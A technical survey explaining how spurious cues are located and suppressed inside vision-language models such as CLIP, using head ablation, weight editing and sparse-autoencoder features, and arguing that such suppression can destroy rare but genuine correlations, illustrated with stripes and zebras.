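# Suppressing spurious visual cues in vision-language models, and the loss of rare but genuine correlations

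## What it means to suppress a visual cue

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images to text, either by matching images with captions or by answering questions about them. Such a model often recognises an object by a cue, which is a visible property such as a texture, colour, background or accompanying object. A cue may be part of the object or may only tend to appear with it. When an accompanying cue causes errors, engineers can look for the part of the network that represents it and weaken that part's effect on the output. This works well as long as nothing else depends on the same cue.

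*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what can happen when a suppressed cue shares its representation with a useful one. If many of a classifier's training photographs of horses come from show jumping, the classifier can learn to count a striped hurdle as evidence for "horse". It will then make mistakes on hurdles without horses and on horses without hurdles. An engineer can remove the hurdle from the network's internal representation of the image, but the hurdle's representation overlaps with that of stripes in general, which distinguish zebras from horses. The corrected classifier is less easily misled by hurdles, but it may now call zebras horses.

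Stripes are good evidence for a zebra but bad evidence for a horse, so removing them would make the model worse at recognizing zebras, even if no other cue were affected. Because the cues overlap, trying to suppress only hurdles would also suppress stripes. The zebra example is an illustration that Bareeva and colleagues did not test. They experimented on image classifiers with no text component, using computer-generated images of birds and photographs of skin lesions. They found that suppression lowered accuracy on images without the unwanted cue, and they propose correcting only the images that meet a set condition.

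### How CLIP classifies without training on the task

The best-known model that matches images with text is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between the two embeddings of each true pair and lowers it for the N² − N false pairings. This objective doesn't separate an object from its usual surroundings, so if captions with the word "horse" often come with pictures of hurdles, a hurdle helps the model pick the right caption.

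The finished model can sort images into classes that nobody trained it to sort, which the field calls zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per class, by default "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder embeds the sentences, the image encoder embeds the image, and the model picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles. In the notation of *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), the rule is

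$$\hat{y} = \underset{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}}{\arg\max}\; \frac{f_{\text{img}}(x) \cdot f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))}{\|f_{\text{img}}(x)\|\;\|f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))\|}$$

Here x is the image, N is now the number of classes, p(y_i) is the sentence for class y_i, f_img and f_text are the two encoders, and the double bars denote a vector's length. Radford and colleagues also rescale the similarities and turn them into probabilities, which changes the model's confidence but not which class scores highest. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs.

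A user of a vision-language model can change the classes at any time by writing new sentences. This makes suppression riskier than in an ordinary classifier, because removing a cue from the image encoder also removes it for any classes users add later.

Models that answer in text, such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, reuse an encoder of this kind and feed its output to a language model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma 3, in which an encoder called SigLIP turns the picture into 4,096 patch vectors. The model pools these into 256 vectors, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question.

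### Spurious and genuine correlations

A cue c is evidence for a class y when the cue makes the class more probable, that is, when P(y | c) > P(y). The correlation is spurious if this inequality holds for the training images but fails for the images the model is used on. It is genuine if the inequality holds for both, however rare the class.

A cue can be spurious for one class and genuine for another. Stripes make a horse more likely in show-jumping photographs but not in a field, while they make a zebra more likely almost anywhere. The link between stripes and zebras is no weaker because zebras are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a zebra, every zebra shows its stripes, and one image in 50 shows stripes. Then P(zebra) is 0.1% and P(zebra | stripes) is 5%, fifty times as high. Yet if suppressing the stripe cue made the model miss every zebra, those misses would lower overall accuracy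 by at most 0.1 percentage points, which most people would take for noise.

Other definitions exist. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), for example, treats a feature as spurious if it has no causal link to the label. By that definition, ice behind a polar bear is always spurious. Under the definition by use, the answer depends on the task, because ice is decent evidence of a polar bear for a camera in the Arctic but poor evidence in a collection of zoo photographs. The definition by use suits this problem better, since an engineer about to remove a cue needs to know whether anyone still depends on it.

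Whether a cue is reliable can change from one image to the next. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should not copy a neighbouring car that runs a red light. At a crosswalk, however, the neighbouring car's braking may be the only sign of a pedestrian out of view. They argue that backgrounds similarly become useful when the object is hidden or ambiguous.

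### The argument about texture

Stripes are a texture, and researchers have long argued about how much networks depend on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 classified that cat as an Indian elephant. Across the whole set, among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 77.9% of the network's answers matched the texture, while 95.9% of human observers' answers matched the shape.

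Burgert, Stoll and colleagues later disputed the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). In the hybrid images, the texture also covered the background and contained colour and parts of the outline. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues degraded one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by shuffling small patches of the image. Humans kept 76% under the same shuffling. Models with vision-language training came closest to the human pattern, so the claim that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape is too strong for current models.

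Texture can mislead a classifier built on a fixed image representation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid artificial textures over small photographs and fitted simple classifiers on seven such representations, including one from an open version of CLIP. They then tested the classifiers on images in which the texture indicated a different label from the object. When the texture had matched the label only at chance level during fitting, the classifiers got 56.9% of these images right. When it had always matched, they got 11.4% right and followed the texture 85.5% of the time. Because the encoders never changed, the classifiers must have learned the shortcut during fitting, though they could only use texture information that the representations had preserved.

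### Pathways, suppression and ablation

Burgert and colleagues suppressed cues in the picture. Engineers who want to repair a model do it inside the network, which takes some vocabulary. For each image a network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations. A pathway is the set of internal parts that carry a cue to the output. It can take several forms:

- attention heads, which move information between regions of the image;
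- a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations that grows stronger when the cue is present;
- sparse features, the units of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few, often interpretable, parts;
- a circuit that connects several of these.

Suppression is any intervention that weakens or removes the pathway's effect on the output. The bluntest form, ablation, sets a component's activation to zero or to its average value. Yang and colleagues set features in Gemma 3 to zero, while *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) uses the average value for components that respond to location.

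For CLIP, a little algebra gives the effect on a choice between two classes. Suppose that the image embedding is a sum, z = r + a·v, where v is the direction for stripes, a is how strongly the image shows them, and r is everything else. Sums of this kind are a fair approximation for objects and backgrounds at least. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, compared the embedding of a composite scene with the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.82 for one CLIP encoder and 0.91 for SigLIP 2. Now write t_zebra and t_horse for the embeddings of the two class sentences, scaled to length 1. The image's own length affects both classes equally, so the zebra's lead over the horse is z · (t_zebra − t_horse). Removing the stripes reduces that lead by

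$$a\; v \cdot (t_{\text{zebra}} - t_{\text{horse}})$$

This quantity is large exactly when stripes distinguish the two sentences. Replacing "zebra" with "cow" and reversing the order makes the same expression measure the undeserved advantage that a striped hurdle gives "horse" over "cow", which the engineer wants to remove.

The collateral loss of a suppression is the set of correct predictions it makes wrong, such as the lost zebras. Some of this loss comes from classes that need the cue, and some from entanglement, which means that the internal representations of two cues overlap, so changing one changes the other. An engineer can try to limit the loss with a gate, a test run on each image to determine whether to apply the suppression.

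### Waterbirds, and the cost it cannot show

Waterbirds is the standard test for repairs of this kind. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Each combination of class and background is a group, and Roder and Schweighofer list the sizes of the four groups.

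| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Researchers report it because a model that used only the background would be right on 95% of images in these proportions, yet have a worst-group accuracy of zero. With ordinary training, the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues used reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Test images of any kind can be grouped in the same way, into cells. A cell contains all the images that share one class and one state of the cue, such as zebras with visible stripes.

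Newer models still show a gap between overall and worst-group accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer tested several models on Waterbirds without training them on it. CLIP scored 60.0% overall and 31.5% in the worst group. Qwen3-VL, a more recent model that answers in text, scored 86.5% and 70.6%, so the gap remained even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the background. Zaazou and Thomas measured 74.5% and 51.3% for CLIP, so the scores depend on the set-up, but both papers report the gap.

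*SpurLens* (2025) reports performance gaps on Waterbirds for every multimodal language model in its comparison, but how much of these gaps comes from the background is uncertain. The paper cautions that the models may do worse because the pasted images look unnatural. A low worst-group score can also mean that a model understands the word "waterbird" poorly. Encoders also learn shortcuts from less artificial images, including some that people cannot see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that encoders exploit traces of camera settings and image compression when these are correlated with particular subjects in the training data.

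Waterbirds has a more basic limit for the zebra problem. In the test images, Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each class on each background, so the background carries no information about the class. Scores would drop if a suppression method damaged the features of the birds themselves. But the test has no class that, like the zebra, a model could rightly recognise by its background, so a model could lose all ability to use backgrounds without scoring lower.

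Suppressing a visual cue can do harm when the task changes. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes an inverted version of the usual bird classification task, in which the network has to name the background and the bird is the misleading cue. The pictures were of the same kind and only the label had changed, but networks trained on this version relied on the bird. Wiping out the background would help a network classify the bird but ruin its performance on the inverted task.

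Zaazou and Thomas retrained CLIP's image encoder, rather than switching off a pathway, so that an object gets nearly the same embedding whatever lies behind it. Zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.5% to 87.3% on average and from 51.3% to 72.1% in the worst group. They acknowledge that the method sacrifices the encoder's general ability to recognise backgrounds, but consider the trade-off worthwhile for robust recognition of foreground objects. The retrained encoder would be worse at sorting landscapes, which Waterbirds accuracy doesn't measure.

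## How a pathway in an image encoder is located and switched off

Zaazou and Thomas retrained CLIP's image encoder to make it ignore backgrounds. Engineers can instead leave the trained network unchanged and switch off only the part that carries the unwanted cue. They first have to find that part, which may be one of several hundred attention heads or one of tens of thousands of sparse features. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, made the search practical by writing CLIP's image embedding as a sum of contributions from separate components. If one term carries the cue, an engineer can remove it and keep the rest.

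### The image embedding as a sum

The CLIP models in these experiments use a vision transformer as their image encoder. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch by a vector. It also has one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches and finally becomes the image embedding. Each layer of the network contains several attention heads and a small feed-forward network called an MLP. Heads and MLPs add their output to the class token instead of overwriting it, so its final value is the starting value plus everything the layers have added:

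$$z(I) = P x_0 + \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h}(I) + \sum_{l} m_l(I)$$

Here I is the image, x_0 is the starting value of the class token, and P is the matrix that maps the class token into the space shared with text. The term c_{l,h}(I) is the contribution of head h in layer l, and m_l(I) is the contribution of that layer's MLP. The network also normalises the class token before the last step, but for any one image this only rescales and shifts the terms.

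Since every term lies in the same space as the text embeddings, the earlier calculation for zebras and horses works for a single head. Leaving aside the image's overall length as before, the head's share of the zebra's lead over the horse is

$$c_{l,h}(I) \cdot (t_{\text{zebra}} - t_{\text{horse}})$$

The sum covers only direct contributions, a limitation that Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge. A head also changes what later layers receive, and this indirect effect remains when an engineer removes the head's own term. A cue can therefore partly survive the removal of the head that carries it.

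Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing groups of them with their average over the ImageNet validation images. Replacing all the MLP terms at once lowered zero-shot accuracy by one to three percentage points, depending on model size. Replacing the terms from all but the last four attention layers also made little difference. That leaves 64 heads to examine in ViT-L, the middle of the three sizes they studied.

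They then labelled these heads with an algorithm called TextSpan, which starts from 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it picks the description that accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images, removes the direction matching that description from the output, and repeats the process on what is left. With 60 descriptions per head, the labelled directions alone gave 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the full model.

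Some heads specialise, but many have no clear role. The top descriptions for one head are all places, such as the Arizona desert and Seoul, while other heads deal with colours, letters or the number of objects. The top descriptions for one head in ViT-L are textures, including woven baskets, barcodes and houndstooth, so an engineer looking for the zebra's stripes would probably start there.

To repair the model for Waterbirds, the researchers read the labels and marked by hand every head that dealt with location. They ablated these heads by replacing each one's output with its average, so that it adds the same vector to every image and no longer helps to tell images apart. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for ViT-L. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, and the best of five attempts reached 57.7%. For the smaller ViT-B, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5%, while the random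 control reached 52.3%, so the labels were responsible for less than half of that gain.

Gandelsman and colleagues also published the accuracy for each class and background, which few papers of this kind do. The table gives percentages before and after they ablated the location heads.

| Cell | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
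| Landbirds on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Waterbirds on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |

Accuracy on waterbirds in front of water fell in all three models. The background had supported the right answer in these images, as it usually does in nature. If 95% of the waterbirds in the test images were on water, as in the training images, the ablation would lower ViT-H's accuracy on waterbirds from about 68% to 61%, even though its worst-group accuracy went up. ViT-L's accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point. The loss from removing "location" therefore varies a lot between models of the same family, and an engineer can't predict it from the heads' labels.

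These losses are among birds, which a model can in principle recognise without any background. Gandelsman and colleagues did not test the ablated models on a class that depends on location, such as beaches or subway stations.

### Choosing heads by the mistakes they contribute to

Labelling heads by hand is slow, and two people may disagree about what a list of descriptions means. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Locate-Then-Correct, which selects heads by comparing images the model gets wrong with images it gets right. The method requires images labelled by both class and background.

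Only the mismatched images are useful for this comparison, meaning landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. When bird and background match, the heads that respond to either one favour the same answer, so it is hard to separate them. When they don't match, a wrong answer suggests that the background outweighed the bird. The labelled Waterbirds set that Yeo and colleagues used has 240 such images out of 4,795. Their selection works as follows:

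1. For each mismatched image, compute how much each head's contribution favours one class over the other. Give one point to the head with the highest score and none to the others.
2. Average the points separately over the images the model got wrong and the images it got right. This gives each head two scores, V_NW and V_NC. Each set of scores adds up to 1 across the heads.
3. Subtract the second score from the first and keep the heads for which the difference is large enough.

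In symbols, the selected heads are

$$V_S = \sigma(V_{NW} - V_{NC})$$

where σ is 1 if the difference exceeds a threshold γ and 0 otherwise. The threshold is one divided by the number of heads that received any points. Reversing the subtraction gives the heads that respond to the birds themselves.

Yeo and colleagues replaced the output of the background heads with its average, and found that setting it to zero worked equally well. To amplify the bird heads, they asked the language model GPT-4o to list visual differences between the two classes and turned each difference into a direction u in the shared space. They then doubled the part of each bird head's output that points along u by adding the output's projection on u. They applied both changes to every image, whether or not its background was misleading.

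They tested OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, in three sizes. The table lists worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

| Intervention | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Suppress background heads | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Amplify bird heads | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

The random control shows that it matters which heads the method selects. But most of the improvement comes from amplification, which alone adds 28 points in ViT-L, compared with 7 for suppression alone. Someone worried about collateral loss might therefore try amplifying the good evidence first, since this removes no information from classes whose recognition depends on the background. However, the user must know the classes in advance, because the directions come from the differences between them.

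Yeo and colleagues also came close to testing a class that needs the cue, by asking the model to name the background in the Waterbirds images instead of the bird. Ablating the heads found by their comparison lowered accuracy on this task much less than ablating the heads that contribute most to recognising backgrounds. It also lowered accuracy only slightly when the model had to name the bird and the background together, with sentences such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". They conclude that their method finds heads that associate the background with the bird, and that other heads represent the background itself.

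This separation doesn't seem to be common. If it were, it would solve much of the zebra problem, because an engineer could break the link between stripes and horses and leave stripes available for recognizing zebras. But when Yeo and colleagues studied gender bias in occupation recognition, the same heads were responsible for gender and for its association with occupation. The test on backgrounds also covers only two broad categories, land and water, and a model could lose much detail about places and still tell those apart.

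CounterAnimal is a more realistic test, with photographs of 45 kinds of animal divided into an easy set with common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and a hard set with unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. The model has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yeo and colleagues reused the background heads they had found on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the hard set rose from 54.8% to 55.2% for ViT-B, from 66.1% to 66.3% for ViT-L and from 72.7% to 73.8% for ViT-H. These gains are much smaller than those on Waterbirds.

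Accuracy on the easy set would show whether the intervention harms recognition when the cue is legitimate, as snow is for a polar bear. The paper reports the gap between the easy and hard sets, and adding this gap to the hard-set accuracy gives the easy-set accuracy. For ViT-L, the result is 81.9% for the original model and every method in the comparison, and the other two sizes show the same pattern. Four different interventions are unlikely to leave easy-set accuracy unchanged to a tenth of a point. The researchers seem to have measured it once, on the original model, and used that number throughout. If so, they did not check whether polar bears on snow became harder to recognise.

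When Yeo and colleagues applied the older method in the same comparison, choosing heads by reading TextSpan labels, accuracy on the hard set fell by 2.2, 3.6 and 1.3 points for the three model sizes. The method had raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for all three. So ablating heads that carry location information made the models worse at recognising animals even where the background was unhelpful. Two methods that project a direction out of the final embedding also lowered accuracy on the hard set.

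*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attention Ablation Technique, which selects heads to suppress without specifying a cue. It searches for any set of heads whose suppression brings images closer to their own captions and further from wrong ones. The technique multiplies the attention that a selected head gives to image patches by 0.1 and shifts the remainder to the class token. A genetic algorithm or gradient descent chooses the heads using 1,000 captioned pictures from COCO. On COCO test images, the share of captions for which ViT-B ranked the right picture first rose from 38.8% to 41.3%.

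The technique also caused a loss on ReCoS, another retrieval benchmark. Lin and colleagues found that the average score for natural images rose from 74.8% to 77.4%, but the average for non-natural images fell from 17.1% to 14.6%. On one of the three non-natural-image tasks, the score fell from 27.7% to 20.3%. COCO consists of everyday photographs, so a head useful mainly for other kinds of picture would look useless or harmful during the search. The same could happen to a head useful mainly for zebras if the 1,000 pictures contained none.

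### Editing the weights inside a head

Switching off a whole head can remove too much. The head with the texture descriptions, for example, seems to handle both baskets and barcodes, and an engineer may want to remove only one of them. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SITH to divide each head into smaller parts.

What an attention head does depends on two things. Attention weights, which differ from image to image, determine how much each patch counts. A fixed matrix, W_VO, determines which information passes from the patches to the output. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra, splits this matrix into independent channels:

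$$W_{VO} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each channel measures how strongly its input points along u_i, multiplies the result by the singular value σ_i, and adds that much of v_i to the output. If σ_i is zero, the channel transmits nothing. Each head of ViT-L has 64 channels, so the last four layers have 4,096 in total.

Gentile and colleagues describe each output direction v_i as a combination of five concepts from ConceptNet, a database with more than a million entries. The algorithm favours concepts that are close to the direction and related to each other, since otherwise the five would often make no sense as a group. For instance, it describes one channel as "late December", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter", "winter buds" and "winter in a valley". The method needs no images from the task, but it uses the average embedding of a large picture collection as a correction, because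 CLIP places images and texts in somewhat different regions of the space.

To remove the background cue, they had the language model GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how closely each channel's five concepts relate to backgrounds or locations. They then set the singular value to zero for every channel rated 3 or more. On Waterbirds, this raised ViT-L's overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7% and its worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. Zeroing the same number of random channels lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, to 45.1%.

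Gentile and colleagues also ablated whole heads chosen by TextSpan and got 68.0%, so the finer division improved the result by 2.6 points. This is small compared with how much TextSpan results vary between papers. With ViT-L, TextSpan raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points for Gandelsman and colleagues, 20 for Gentile and colleagues and 17 for Yeo and colleagues. The papers ablate somewhat differently, and each time someone has to decide which heads count as location heads.

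More importantly, Gentile and colleagues change the weights. Their edit affects what later layers receive, so it also reduces the indirect effects that remain when an engineer only removes a term from the final sum. Both the suppression and any collateral loss are therefore more thorough.

Gentile and colleagues select channels to suppress based only on what each channel represents. A channel for winter landscapes might lead to errors on birds but help identify snowploughs, yet the language model rates only how it relates to backgrounds. For Waterbirds, the paper reports overall and worst-group accuracy, but neither includes a class that needs its background. In a separate experiment, they checked for side effects of suppressing channels for violent and sexual content. The share of harmless text queries that returned the right picture among the first ten results fell from 75.1% to 74.5%.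 This is reassuring about average retrieval but doesn't show how suppression affected rare subjects.

### Ablating sparse features

Channels and heads are parts that the network happens to have. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own parts, usually many more of them. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained such autoencoders on every layer of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. At each layer, the autoencoder rewrites a vector x of 768 activations as

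$$x = \sum_{j} f_j(x)\, n_j + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where n_j is the fixed direction of feature j, f_j(x) is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. There are 49,152 features, and most are inactive at any one time.

To find the features for a cue, Joseph and colleagues split the training images into those that show the cue, D_A, and those that don't, D_Ā. They select every feature whose average activation is higher in the first set by more than a threshold τ:

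$$F = \{\, j : \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_A}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\bar{A}}}[f_j(x)] + \tau \,\}$$

The researchers set the selected features to zero on every image. A lower threshold removes more features, so the threshold controls how aggressive the suppression is. They tried a range of thresholds on validation images and used two rules to choose among them. The strict rule required the best overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed rule selected for the largest improvement in the worst group and allowed accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to 4%.

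On Waterbirds, the strict rule raised worst-group accuracy from 22.43% to only 24.61%, even at the best layer. The starting accuracy was much lower than that of the larger models. With the standard type of autoencoder, accuracy did not change in seven of the twelve layers. The relaxed rule raised worst-group accuracy to 36.6% and overall accuracy from 68.81% to 70.07%. Ablating random features had almost no effect, so the selection finds features that matter for the task. Results were better on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where the task was to classify gender and the misleading cue was blond hair. The strict rule raised worst-group accuracy from 77.78% to 81.11%, and the relaxed rule raised it to 86.67%.

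On Waterbirds, most of the benefit therefore required accepting losses elsewhere. Joseph and colleagues set the acceptable loss at 4%, which is useful because many papers leave it unspecified. But the limit applies to each group as a whole, not to the classes within it. If zebras made up 3% of a group, a model could stop recognising them and remain within the limit. A class that is missing from the validation images has no protection. The published tables contain only overall and worst-group figures, so they don't show which groups lost accuracy.

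Even the strict rule can reduce accuracy on new images. With a different type of autoencoder, switching off the first-layer features that the rule selected lowered worst-group accuracy on the test images from 22.43% to 20.25%, although the threshold had seemed harmless on the validation images.

The paper's best result is against typographic attacks, which exploit CLIP's ability to read text in images. For example, writing "tiger" across a photograph of something else can make CLIP answer "tiger". Joseph and colleagues compared pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with copies that had words written on them, and selected the features that were more active on the copies. They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. This threshold allows angles of up to 78 degrees, so the added features can be quite different from the original ones.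 They removed 495 of the 49,152 features in the last layer. Accuracy under attack rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79% on three benchmarks.

The intervention lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 percentage points. Joseph and colleagues don't break this down by class, so the paper doesn't show which classes were affected. On the standard ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, a 0.7-point drop would be a net loss of 350 correct predictions. That could mean about one extra mistake for every three classes, which hardly anyone would notice, or it could mean that the model no longer recognizes seven classes at all. Writing is a genuine cue for ImageNet's menus, street signs, crossword puzzles, comic books, book jackets and websites, so these are the first classes to check after removing a model's ability to read. Anyone who computes the overall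 accuracy already has the prediction for every image, so the check needs no new data.

### Following a cue through the layers

Joseph and colleagues select features that are active when the cue is present, but an active feature does not necessarily affect the answer. When they turned up each of 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, only 1,322 clearly changed CLIP's output. The others may work only in combination, or may represent something outside the test's 5,000-word vocabulary. Selecting features by activity can therefore include some whose removal does not help suppress the cue and may reduce accuracy on another class.

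*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a way to select features by their estimated effect. It uses sparse autoencoders in all layers and traces how features in one layer influence features in the next. The importance of the connection from feature u to a later feature d is

$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \; \nabla_u d \; (u - u')$$

Here m is the score of the target class relative to the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. The first factor is how much the class score changes with d, the second is how much d changes with u, and the third is how far u is from its median. The product estimates how much of the class score depends on u through d.

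The search starts in the last layer, with the features that matter most for the target class. It then selects the features in the previous layer that connect most strongly to those already chosen, and repeats this down to the first layer. The result is a circuit, which an engineer can inspect for features that represent a background or an accompanying object. The method removes a feature by setting it to its median value, which usually switches it off because most features are inactive on most images.

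The paper tests whether these circuits account for what the networks do, using an ordinary image classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. With only the circuit's features in place, CLIP retained 82.3% of the target class's score, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 27.0% for random features. The ordinary classifier retained 94.1%. The connections also seem to be real, since removing the selected features in one layer of CLIP reduced the activation of the selected features in later layers by about 54%, compared with 31% in random circuits.

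They then used the method to reduce spurious correlations in ImageNet classifiers, with a person involved in the edits. These classifiers have a fixed list of labels, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a model whose users can add new classes. A person inspecting the circuit may notice that a feature has legitimate uses, which is an advantage over an automatic threshold. But the circuit contains only what matters for the target class. Someone inspecting the "horse" circuit sees the stripe feature and its effect on horses, but would have to trace the "zebra" circuit separately to learn that zebras depend on it.

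The tests of the circuits have the same restriction. They measure how well a circuit explains the score of its own class and how its features affect one another, so they can't reveal damage to a second class that uses the same features. They also use 1,500 random ImageNet images, which is one or two per class. That is enough to calculate an average over all classes, but far too few to show that one class has lost its main cue.

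Sharing of this kind is common in these networks. The researchers examined thousands of features by hand and found one, beyond the early layers of the ordinary classifier, that responds to the foreheads of various animals. If this feature were in the circuit for a single breed of dog and an engineer set it to its median on every image, the classifier would also lose it for all the other animals.

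## Why a cue that misleads for one class can identify another

Even if the suppression removes only the stripe cue, how much harder zebras become to recognise depends on the other evidence in the image.

Suppose that stripes appear on 98% of zebras and in 5% of horse photographs, where they come from hurdles. Suppose also that an animal stands in an awkward pose that is twice as common among horses, that pose and stripes are independent within each species, and that the two species are equally common. The odds that a striped animal in this pose is a zebra are then

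$$\frac{P(\text{zebra} \mid \text{stripes, pose})}{P(\text{horse} \mid \text{stripes, pose})} = \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.98}{0.05} \times \frac{1}{2} = 9.8$$

The stripes and the pose together give odds of 9.8 to 1 for a zebra. Removing the stripes leaves only the pose, which lowers the odds to 1 to 2 and makes "horse" the best answer.

Among animals in this pose, a classifier that uses stripes correctly identifies 98% of zebras and 95% of horses. After suppression, it labels every animal a horse, so its accuracy rises to 100% on horses and falls to zero on zebras. In a pose that favoured zebras, it would still recognise them without using their stripes. Suppression therefore causes errors on zebra images where the remaining evidence is weak or misleading, and an average over all zebras can hide this loss.

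The classifier's purpose also matters. If horses outnumber zebras 20 to 1, the odds that a striped animal in the awkward pose is a zebra drop to about 1 to 2, so someone who only wants to minimize mistakes should answer "horse" despite the stripes. Someone searching for zebras still needs the stripes, because they raise the chance that an animal in this pose is a zebra from 1 in 41 to about 1 in 3.

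*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) describes a cue that misleads for most classes but helps identify one. Many carton photographs in ImageNet's training set have a Chinese watermark across the middle, as do many in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every ImageNet test image, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability it assigned to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%. Its accuracy on cartons, however, rose by 40 percentage points.

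The watermark lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION by 4.9 points overall but raised it by 12 points on cartons, which is six images out of 50. The model's average probability for "carton" hardly changed, so the watermark must have caused most of the mistakes in some way other than making the model favor "carton". Li and colleagues did not suppress the watermark cue inside the model, but doing so would presumably remove the gain on cartons.

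### Necessary and irrelevant cues

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, propose a way to tell cues that a model can do without from cues that it needs. They study language models, with no images involved. For a cue x and a label y, they use two probabilities from the theory of causation:

$$PN = P\big(Y(X \neq x) \neq y \mid X = x,\; Y = y\big)$$

$$PS = P\big(Y(X = x) = y \mid X \neq x,\; Y \neq y\big)$$

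Here Y(·) is the label an example would have if someone changed the cue. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that replacing the cue would change the label. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would change that label to y. Both are averages over the rest of the text.

In a film review, the director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency for the review's sentiment. The word "not" is often necessary for a negative judgement, but adding it to an arbitrary sentence doesn't reliably produce one. Joshi and colleagues call a cue spurious to the extent that it is insufficient, so by their definition a cue can be both spurious and necessary.

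Stripes can mislead a model about a horse but help it identify a zebra. They are not sufficient for the label "zebra", since a horse behind a striped hurdle is still a horse. But they are usually necessary, since people would mostly call a zebra with a plain brown coat something else. For the label "horse", the hurdle's stripes are neither necessary nor sufficient. An engineer would therefore have to estimate necessity for every class that might use the cue, not just the class with the errors.

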